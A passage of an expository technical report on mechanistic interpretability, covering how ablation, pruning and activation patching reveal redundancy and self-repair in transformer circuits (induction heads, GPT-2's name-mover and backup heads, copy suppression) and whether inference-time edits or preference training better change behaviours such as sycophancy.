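# Redundancy in Language Model Circuits and the Limits of Inference-Time Behavioural Editing

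## Components, ablation, editing and preference training

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each containing many small components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what such components compute, try to find the components that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a name, recalling a fact, agreeing with a mistaken user or refusing a dangerous request. They call the set of components and connections that carries out one task a circuit. They can then switch off parts of the circuit while the model runs and see whether the behaviour stops.

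Removing a component that carries a behaviour often leaves all or most of the behaviour intact. The usual explanation is redundancy, meaning that more components carry the behaviour than it needs. Some researchers conclude that developers should change behaviour by further training and should not expect much from editing a running model. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a removal measures, how a behaviour can survive one, and what training does that an edit does not.

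### From components to logits

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer updates this stream through two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (feed-forward) layer processes each position separately, and its individual units are called MLP neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes every component as reading the stream and adding its output back to it. A later component can therefore cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

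McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this for layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per possible next token, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, the logit of a token $i$ is a sum as well:

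$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\left(z^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right)\right) G\,W_U\right]_i$$

Here $z^0$ is the vector for the current token before any layer has acted, $\sigma$ measures the overall size of the final stream, and $G$ is a learned rescaling. With $\sigma$ fixed, each head and neuron contributes separately to the logit, and the contributions add up. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

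Component outputs add together in the residual stream, but the output of a head in layer 20 depends nonlinearly on everything layers 1 to 19 have added. Removing an early component can therefore change later terms in the sum.

### Ablation and what it measures

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run with something that carries no information about the input. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, applies zero ablation to a set $H$ of heads by setting the output of each head in $H$ to 0 and leaving the other heads' outputs unchanged. It uses this as a crude test of whether a task needs the heads, and acknowledges that mean ablation, or ablation with values from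 a matched counterfactual prompt, is often better for reconstructing circuits.

The measured importance of a component depends heavily on the value that replaces it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It removes the component's own contribution, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it can "spoof" later components by giving them a value that belongs to a different input or clashes with the rest of the stream. To separate the two effects, they search for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the loss caused by zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that caused by resample ablation and 33.0 per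 cent of that caused by mean ablation. Most of the loss that the ordinary methods measure on this task therefore comes from spoofing. A behaviour that disappears after zero ablation may have disappeared because of spoofing, whereas one that survives has passed a fairly harsh test.

A further distinction concerns what the rest of the model does during the ablation. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output logit when an experimenter replaces that component's output and holds every other component at its original value. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. Write $Y$ for the logit, $Z$ for the ablated component, $z'$ for the replacement value and $M$ for all the other components, whose values on the original prompt are $m$. Then

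$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y_{\text{original}}$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y_{\text{original}}$$

Subtracting the direct effect of ablating a component from the total effect gives the response of the later components. This response adds to the damage if they depended on the ablated component, and reduces it if they compensate for the component's absence, which is called self-repair.

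Activation patching can test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests necessity by checking whether the behaviour disappears. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency by checking whether the behaviour returns. People often run one of these tests and report the conclusion of the other, but the results can differ when components are redundant, because a component may then be sufficient without being necessary.

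### Three ways to survive a removal

In a simple case of duplication, heads A and B both detect the same name in a prompt, and a later MLP neuron adds 4 logits to that name's score if at least one detection reaches the residual stream. Ablating either head alone leaves the score unchanged, because the other is sufficient to trigger the neuron. Ablating both lowers the score by 4 logits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. It requires a nonlinear step, here the neuron, to cap the combined effect. If each head simply added 4 logits to the score, the two together would add 8, and ablating either one would lower the score by 4.

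The inputs to an OR gate are hard to find by removing components one at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that corrupting either input alone leaves the output unchanged, while restoring either one repairs it. An AND gate, which needs both inputs, gives the reverse pattern. Most automated methods of circuit discovery work by corrupting components, or noising, and Chen and colleagues prove that noising cannot recover a complete OR gate. They also show that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output, which researchers usually aim for, includes just one input from each OR gate. Ablating every part of such a circuit would leave the other input to each OR gate in place.

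There is some evidence that this problem occurs in trained language models as well as toy diagrams. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but the researchers found no reliable sign that they computed different things. Repeated extractions under the same conditions also gave different circuits. The circuit reported for a behaviour may therefore be one of several adequate ones.

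A behaviour can also survive ablation without any duplicate detector or nonlinear cap if its components contribute far more than it needs. Suppose ten heads each add 1 logit to an answer whose closest rival scores 2.9, and the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. Removing five heads lowers the answer's score from 10 to 5 but leaves the output unchanged. With seven heads removed, the answer scores 3 and still ranks first. Removing an eighth lowers its score to 2, and the output changes.

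This model involves no self-repair. The damage starts with the first removal and is visible in the probabilities. If only these two answers are possible, the chance of the first drops from 99.9 per cent with all ten heads to 89 per cent with five and 52 per cent with three. Whether the behaviour "survived" the loss of five heads depends on whether one counts winning answers or measures logits. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a real case of heads that add up in this way. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the model the paper examines, performance was about the same when one particular induction head was ablated as when that head was the only one kept.

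In compensation, a later component offsets the loss of an earlier one by adding more to the logit or subtracting less. Suppose that head A adds 4 logits and a later head B adds nothing. Ablating A changes B's input, and B now adds 2.8. The direct effect of the ablation is a loss of 4, and the total effect is a loss of 1.2. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would rate A at less than a third of what it contributes in the intact model. These proportions are consistent with the estimate by McGrath and colleagues that later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

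*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is "a standing coefficient", meaning that the output of a head like B always varies in proportion to some part of its input, rather than switching on in an emergency. An ablation supplies only one data point, which cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so the paper varies the size of the intervention in four instruction-tuned models and in GPT-2 small. In the example, B would return 0.7 logits for every logit missing from A. If A's output were halved, 2 logits would be lost and B would return 1.4, leaving a loss of 0.6. If B were a switch with a high trigger point, the loss would be the full 2. A proportional response therefore weakens a small edit to the model by the same fraction as a large one.

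### Removing several components at once

Since single removals can miss all of this, the natural next step is to remove components together and compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. For two components, with $\delta$ standing for the logits lost,

$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity, the joint effect beyond the single effects, and extends it to sets of any size. The quantity has the following values for the examples above and, for contrast, an AND gate.

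| Arrangement | Lost without A | Lost without B | Lost without both | Joint loss minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates (OR gate, 4 logits) | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Compensation (B returns 2.8 of 4) | 1.2 | 0 | 4 | +2.8 |
| Two of the ten additive heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Components in series (AND gate, 4 logits) | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

A positive result means that one component was covering for the other. In the compensation row, the excess is exactly the 2.8 logits that B had been returning. The result for the AND gate is negative because removing either component already loses all 4 logits. The result for the additive heads is zero on the logit scale, but if the same ten heads were scored by whether the answer wins, removing any one would have no effect, while removing eight together would have the full effect. Whether the test shows redundancy in the same heads can therefore depend on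 the unit of measurement.

Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main heads of GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) finds something similar in GPT-2 for a community of heads that includes the induction heads, where removing the whole community does far more damage than the sum of removing each head alone. The paper calls such non-additivity "the signature of redundancy".

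The term "redundancy" is not used consistently, however. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer that classifies particle jets in physics, uses it for cases where ablating two components together causes a smaller loss than the sum of their individual losses. For one pair of heads, the joint loss is 0.732 and the sum is 2.244. At least one of those heads must therefore have done more damage when ablated alone than the two did together, which is not how spare capacity would behave. The heads may well be redundant in the paper's sense, that they write overlapping information. Readers who see two components called "redundant" should check whether the joint loss is larger or smaller than the sum. In this report, redundancy means spare capacity, which is indicated by a joint loss larger than the sum.

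The difficulty is the number of combinations. A circuit of 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and one of 400 has $2^{400}$. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore proposes training a model so that its circuit shrinks to a testable size. Chen and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They run both noising and denoising, then classify each connection by which of the two detects it. Connections detected only by noising belong to AND gates, those detected only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those detected by both are additive.

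Gong and colleagues remove a set of components that the analyst already has, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown. They also prove that some second measurement of this kind is necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. The two then cannot be distinguished by any score built from those quantities.

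### Ways of changing a model

Ablation began as a measurement technique. When used to change behaviour, it is one of several kinds of edit, which differ in what they remove.

Removing components switches off chosen heads or neurons and leaves everything else. Projection ablation ignores components and works on a direction in the residual stream. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the direction associated with a behaviour, and $h$ is the stream at some layer, the edit is

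$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the stream has a value of 3 along $v$, the edit sets it to 0, whether one head or thirty heads produced that value. It therefore removes the contributions of all duplicate heads that write along $v$ before the edited layer. It does not remove what heads write along other directions, or what later layers add along $v$ unless the editor repeats the projection there. Steering instead adds a vector, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign.

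All of these are inference-time edits, which change activations during a run and leave the stored weights as they were.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) show that adding directions can reproduce much of a behaviour even when removing them has little effect. They studied three hypothesised varieties of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated view when it would otherwise answer differently, and extracted up to eight directions for each. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the behavioural shift for flattery in search of approval, 86 per cent for agreement out of warmth and 40 per cent for agreement that avoids conflict. Projecting directions out of a sycophantic run had less than 7 per cent of the effect on the output that wiping the whole layer had. Jain and colleagues conclude that the representation is redundant. However,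 they projected directions out of only one layer at a time, and only at the last token, so later heads could still fetch the same information from earlier positions. The result does not show what a projection at every layer and position would do.

Weight editing changes selected stored weights directly, usually with a formula derived for the purpose. It can have the same effect as an inference-time edit. For example, setting a head's output weights to zero is equivalent to zero-ablating that head on every later input. Fine-tuning also changes stored weights, but an optimiser finds the new values. It runs the model on examples, computes how a small change in each weight would alter a measure of error (the gradient), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. *HeadEdit* (2026), which proposes a method that works through the unembedding matrix, distinguishes both kinds of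 weight change from decoding-time methods, which adjust the choice of the next token after the model has produced its scores, for example with the help of a second model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the kind of fine-tuning that matters most for the cases to come. It uses triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) shows how to make these triples without human writers. The preferred answer is a model's response to a clean prompt, and the rejected answer is its response to the same prompt wrapped in text that induces the bad behaviour. Training then uses the wrapped prompt with that pair of answers.

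The loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the triples in the data. The weights under training are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. (Here $\pi$ is a probability, where earlier it was a logit; both usages are standard.) $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the copy from which training began. The function $\operatorname{sig}(s)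 = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the trained model to the reference, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it drift further. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls $\beta$ the coefficient of a KL penalty, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sets $\beta$ as low as 0.001 in a baseline run.

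At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the expression inside the function is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss is about 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6.

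The formula names no head, neuron or direction. It refers to the model's insides only through the probabilities of whole answers, and those probabilities depend on every layer. The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\operatorname{sig}(-s)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

with $s$ the expression inside $\operatorname{sig}$ in the loss. The factor $\operatorname{sig}(-s)$ is large for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and shrinks as the gap grows. The bracket has one entry for each weight under training, so the gradient can reach every trainable weight in the model, in all layers at once. How far a given weight moves is another matter. A weight that makes no difference to either answer at that moment has a gradient of zero, and the person running the training decides which weights are trainable in the first place. *HeadEdit*,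 for instance, compares itself with a DPO baseline that uses LoRA, a common economy measure that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them.

### The argument from redundancy to training

With these terms in place, the inference from failed edits to training runs as follows.

1. More components carry a behaviour than an edit removes.
2. So the edit fails, because the remaining components still produce the behaviour.
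3. Training adjusts many components together.
4. So training is the better way to change the behaviour.

In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), Enkhbayar fine-tuned small models on insecure code wrapped in warnings not to use it, and they learned to write the insecure code anyway. He tried to undo this while the model ran by using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many separate features. He picked four features that were especially active when insecure code appeared and clamped them to zero, but the rate of insecure code stayed at 88 per cent. His explanation is that "redundant circuits compensate during the forward pass" (a single run of the model). He then fine-tuned the model with the same features clamped throughout training, and the rate dropped to 0. He concludes from this contrast that unlearning "requires gradient-based modification,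 not activation clamping".

This account infers compensation from the failed clamp, but the paper reports no joint removal or measurement of direct effects that would show it. It is also unclear where the 88 per cent figure comes from, because the main experiment gives 76.7 per cent for models trained on the warnings. The two figures may come from different models, since the behavioural tests used Llama 3.2 3B and the features came from Gemma 2 2B. The training that worked was also partly ablation and used no preference pairs. The DPO version of the argument keeps steps 1 and 2 but bases step 3 on the loss given above, whose gradient can reach components that no one has identified.

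## Pruned heads and induction heads: how many can be removed

The argument from redundancy to training begins with the claim that more components carry a behaviour than an edit removes. The oldest evidence for this claim comes from pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. In 2019, two groups found that transformers could lose a large share of their attention heads and still score almost as well.

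### The 2019 pruning studies

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two trained models without retraining them. One model translated English into French and had 16 heads in every attention layer. The other was BERT, a 2018 language model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask $\xi_h$ and removed a head by changing its mask from 1 to 0 (zero ablation).

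Removing any single head from the translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had little effect. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and no single removal from the encoder lowered the score by more than 0.53.

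To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$. The score estimates how strongly the loss responds to a slight change in the mask. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others could average out to zero. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On three other tasks BERT tolerated the loss of 50 or 60 per cent.

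Heads are ranked by their importance in the intact model, so two duplicate heads can both score low and be removed early. That could explain part of the sharp fall. But a perfect ranking would produce much the same curve, because it would leave the important heads until last. The curve alone therefore does not show whether there are duplicates.

Some layers need far more of their heads than others. Michel and colleagues could cut any one of BERT's layers to its single best head without a significant loss in performance. The same cut to the translation model's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points.

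Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share of heads, but they retrained the model as they did so. They took a trained English–Russian translation model, gave each head a gate $g_i$, and continued training with a charge for every head that stayed open:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on a standard translation dataset, and removing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. When all 144 heads in the model had gates, keeping only 58 lowered BLEU by 0.24 on the standard dataset.

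The last heads to be pruned had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. As more heads were removed, some of the remaining ones took on extra functions, and heads that had tracked position began to track syntax as well. The pruned heads were therefore not all unused, because training moved some functions to the heads that remained. The result shows how few heads a retrained encoder needs, but it is much weaker evidence of how many heads a model could lose without retraining.

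Later accounts report these figures inconsistently. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Michel and colleagues with removing 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads, and Voita and colleagues with keeping 92 per cent of performance with 17 per cent of heads. Neither figure is in the original papers. The most that Michel and colleagues report pruning across BERT is 60 per cent of heads, on one sentiment task.

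Recent models also lose little accuracy when some heads are pruned. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) prunes heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. At 12.5 per cent pruning, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.648 to 0.641 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 for Qwen3-4B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, worsened more than accuracy did.

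### What an average score hides

A stable benchmark score does not show that any particular behaviour is redundant. If 50 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions depend on one behaviour, a pruned model that has lost it gets those 50 wrong, and its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, less than Gemma-3-4B lost above. If none of the questions depend on the behaviour, the score does not change. Michel and colleagues raised a version of this problem, noting that their results held only for specific and rather small test sets. When they repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each task, the effects correlated at above 0.5. This is some evidence that the effects carry over to different text, but not that they carry over to a different task.

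In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning heads that were redundant for one of two language-modelling benchmarks substantially reduced the number of memorised training passages that models reproduced word for word. Performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads held steady or improved. The reduction in reproduced passages grew with the number of heads removed, whichever benchmark was used to choose them.

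The paper infers that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads. Even if it is, removing more heads reduced memorisation further. A behaviour spread over many heads survives pruning only if some of those heads are surplus to it. Pruning suppressed a specific behaviour here, with no sign of damage on the benchmark that guided it.

Removing whole layers has similar effects. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing a single layer could sharply reduce scores on school mathematics problems and programming tasks, while scores on summarisation stayed largely stable and those on classification benchmarks were relatively robust. The layers that mattered most differed across model families and tasks.

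An extreme case is Jamba, a hybrid model that combines attention layers with layers of another kind. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) removed all of Jamba's attention while the model read the prompt, and its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell by only 6.6 points. The paper argues that Jamba's attention specialises in retrieval (finding a particular item in a long text), which GLUE hardly tests.

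### Removing the heads that copy

To find out whether one behaviour is redundant, researchers need a measure of that behaviour alone. Copying by induction heads has one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives a model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Nothing in training helps to predict random tokens, so the model can do well on the second block only by copying from the first. The induction gain is the difference in average loss:

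$$G = \bar{\ell}_{\text{first block}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{second block}}$$

For GPT-2 small, the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the gain $G$ is 12.40 nats. An ablation destroys a fraction $1 - G_{\text{ablated}}/G_{\text{intact}}$ of the gain.

The paper mean-ablates three sets of heads in each of six models: the five clearest induction heads, a larger group, and the larger group without any of those five. It picks the five by where they attend, and finds the larger group from the weights alone, by clustering heads whose output directions line up with the directions that other heads read. For comparison, it ablates random sets of the same size as the larger group, some of which also match its number of heads in each layer.

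| Model | Heads in group | Lost without five heads | Lost without the group's other heads | Lost without whole group | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
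| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The random columns give the median of five sets. A loss above 100 per cent means the model predicted the second block worse than the first.

Ablating the five heads never eliminated copying, and barely reduced it in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. Ablating the whole group removed most or all copying in every model. The comparison with random heads is convincing for GPT-2 small and GPT-2-medium, where ablating random sets removed less than 3 per cent of copying, and fairly convincing for Pythia-160m.

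GPT-Neo had no fair control. Removing random sets of heads destroyed 63.5 or 97.1 per cent of its gain, so the 101.3 per cent destroyed by removing the group may reflect a fragile model more than a special set of heads. The paper treats this result as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the group includes more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, which leaves too few others for a matching set. The layer-matched controls therefore had to reuse 222 of the group's heads, and removing them destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain.

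The size-matched controls for Pythia-2.8B used only heads from outside the group and destroyed 2.9 per cent, but more of their heads are in other layers. The controls are also not very independent, because any two sets of 443 heads drawn from the remaining 581 must share at least 305. The 97.1 per cent result therefore shows that copying depends on something within a very large part of the model, but does little to narrow down where.

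Removing a whole group of heads also worsens prediction on ordinary text. Ablating the five heads raised GPT-2 small's loss there by only 0.09 nats, although it raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.21 to 7.65. A researcher who looked only at ordinary text would have called those heads nearly dispensable. Ablating all thirty heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40 per cent. In GPT-2-large the rise was 4.8 nats, which divides that probability by about 120, so the edit damaged much more than copying.

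### Why copying survives the loss of five heads

Part of the answer may be that five heads are too few. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above a fixed induction score and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. If GPT-2-medium has a similar number, ablating five leaves most of them intact, and the model can keep copying without any self-repair.

GPT-2 small also has a more specific kind of redundancy. Its group includes a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and supplies information that induction heads use. Ablating this head alone destroyed 1.9 per cent of the gain. Apart from this head and five induction heads, the group has 24 heads, and ablating those destroyed 13.5 per cent. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9 per cent, far more than the 15.4 per cent from adding the two separate losses, which indicates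 spare capacity by the joint-removal test.

The same test gives the opposite result when it compares the five induction heads with those 25. Their separate losses add up to 133.7 per cent, but the joint loss is 94.7 per cent, as expected of components in series. Both results may arise because several heads can supply the information about previous tokens, while the five induction heads are its main users. The paper does not trace this route, but the thirty heads are clearly not interchangeable.

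The number of heads that must be removed to impair a behaviour also varies with the model and the task. In eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zero-ablated only the top induction head. This damaged copying significantly more than ablating random heads did in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the difference was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did as much damage or more, so copying depends on more than attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether the model could recognise patterns after seeing ten examples. Ablating one induction head had a minimal effect, but ablating three or more cut recall on inputs that contained the pattern by about 76 per cent.

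### The same removal on different inputs

An informal experiment posted on a forum by a data scientist in 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. The prompt lists four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then counts off three of them. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat has to supply the fourth. The clean version counts off peach, orange and grape, so the answer is mango. The corrupted version replaces orange with mango in the count, so the answer is orange.

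On the clean prompt, zeroing all 16 heads of layer 12 left mango with 92.6 per cent of its lead over orange. On the corrupted prompt, where orange had led by 10.72 logits, the same ablation left the two fruits' logits almost equal. The poster concluded that other routes normally make the layer redundant, and that the corruption disables them.

A simpler explanation is that the model may need layer 12 only when it has to work out which fruit is missing. On the clean prompt, copying alone gives the right answer, because mango came after "Grape and" in the original list. On the corrupted prompt, copying still gives mango, and the model has to identify the missing fruit instead. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, and it is one informal result from a single pair of prompts in one small model.

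Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, gives more systematic evidence that a head's role depends on the prompt. He studied five families of computation in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He selected heads where ablating the head removed the behaviour, restoring it brought the behaviour back, and its activations encoded the relevant information in a simple linear form. When he copied these heads' activations into a different prompt, they routinely failed to transfer the computation. Removing heads chosen on one set of prompts therefore needs to be tested on others, including prompts where the model can't reach the same answer by an easier method.

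## Backup heads in a name-completion task

The best-documented case of a behaviour surviving ablation comes from a task whose prompts hardly vary. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

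The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main score was the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56 logits, and the model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues matched this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144.

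Nine heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" has appeared before. Some attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others are induction heads, supported by previous-token heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from John.

Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mainly to Mary and raise the logit of "Mary". Here 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, also attend to Mary but lower the logit. The remaining eight heads in the circuit are the backups.

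Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on one with three unrelated names, then replaced what a single head sends to the output with its value from the second run. They held all other attention heads at their values from the normal prompt but recomputed the MLP layers. The result is close to the direct effect defined earlier.

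### Ablating the name movers

Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to check for others they had missed. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about who should receive the drink. The margin fell by only 5 per cent.

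When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before now raised the logit of "Mary". They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, counting only those that belonged to no other group and affected the margin by more than 2 per cent. The number depends on that threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John".

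Gong and colleagues later measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin, before and after the ablation. They used zero ablation and their own sample of prompts. Their starting margin was lower than the 2022 figure, and the drop was larger, at 11 per cent.

| Direct contribution to the margin (logits) | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
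| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up to the whole margin because other parts of the model also contribute to it. The ablation directly removed 2.52 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.28, so later components compensated for about 89 per cent of the loss. The known backups supplied about 1.1 logits and the other heads about 1.2. Each column uses that run's own final rescaling, which may account for part of the change. The eight known backup heads supplied only about half of the recovery, although people often summarise this case by saying that they take over.

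### Copy suppression

Part of the rest comes from the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", early components predict "love", because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of whichever token the residual stream currently predicts and lowers that token's logit, which in this case leaves more probability for "war".

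They tested both parts of this account on the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. For 95.7 per cent, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. When they deleted everything the head does except these two operations, the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

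In the name task, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers the same suppression. Suppose the name movers add 4 logits and the suppressing heads subtract 0.3 for each logit added, or 1.2 in total. Ablating the name movers removes both effects, so the margin falls by 2.8 rather than 4.

The suppressing heads follow the same rule in both runs, but they subtract less when there is less to subtract from. This looks like repair because the final logit is a sum. An experimenter who compares the direct effect with the total effect finds 1.2 logits restored, exactly as if another head had added them.

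McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the repair each later head $c$ accounts for by comparing its direct contribution before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$:

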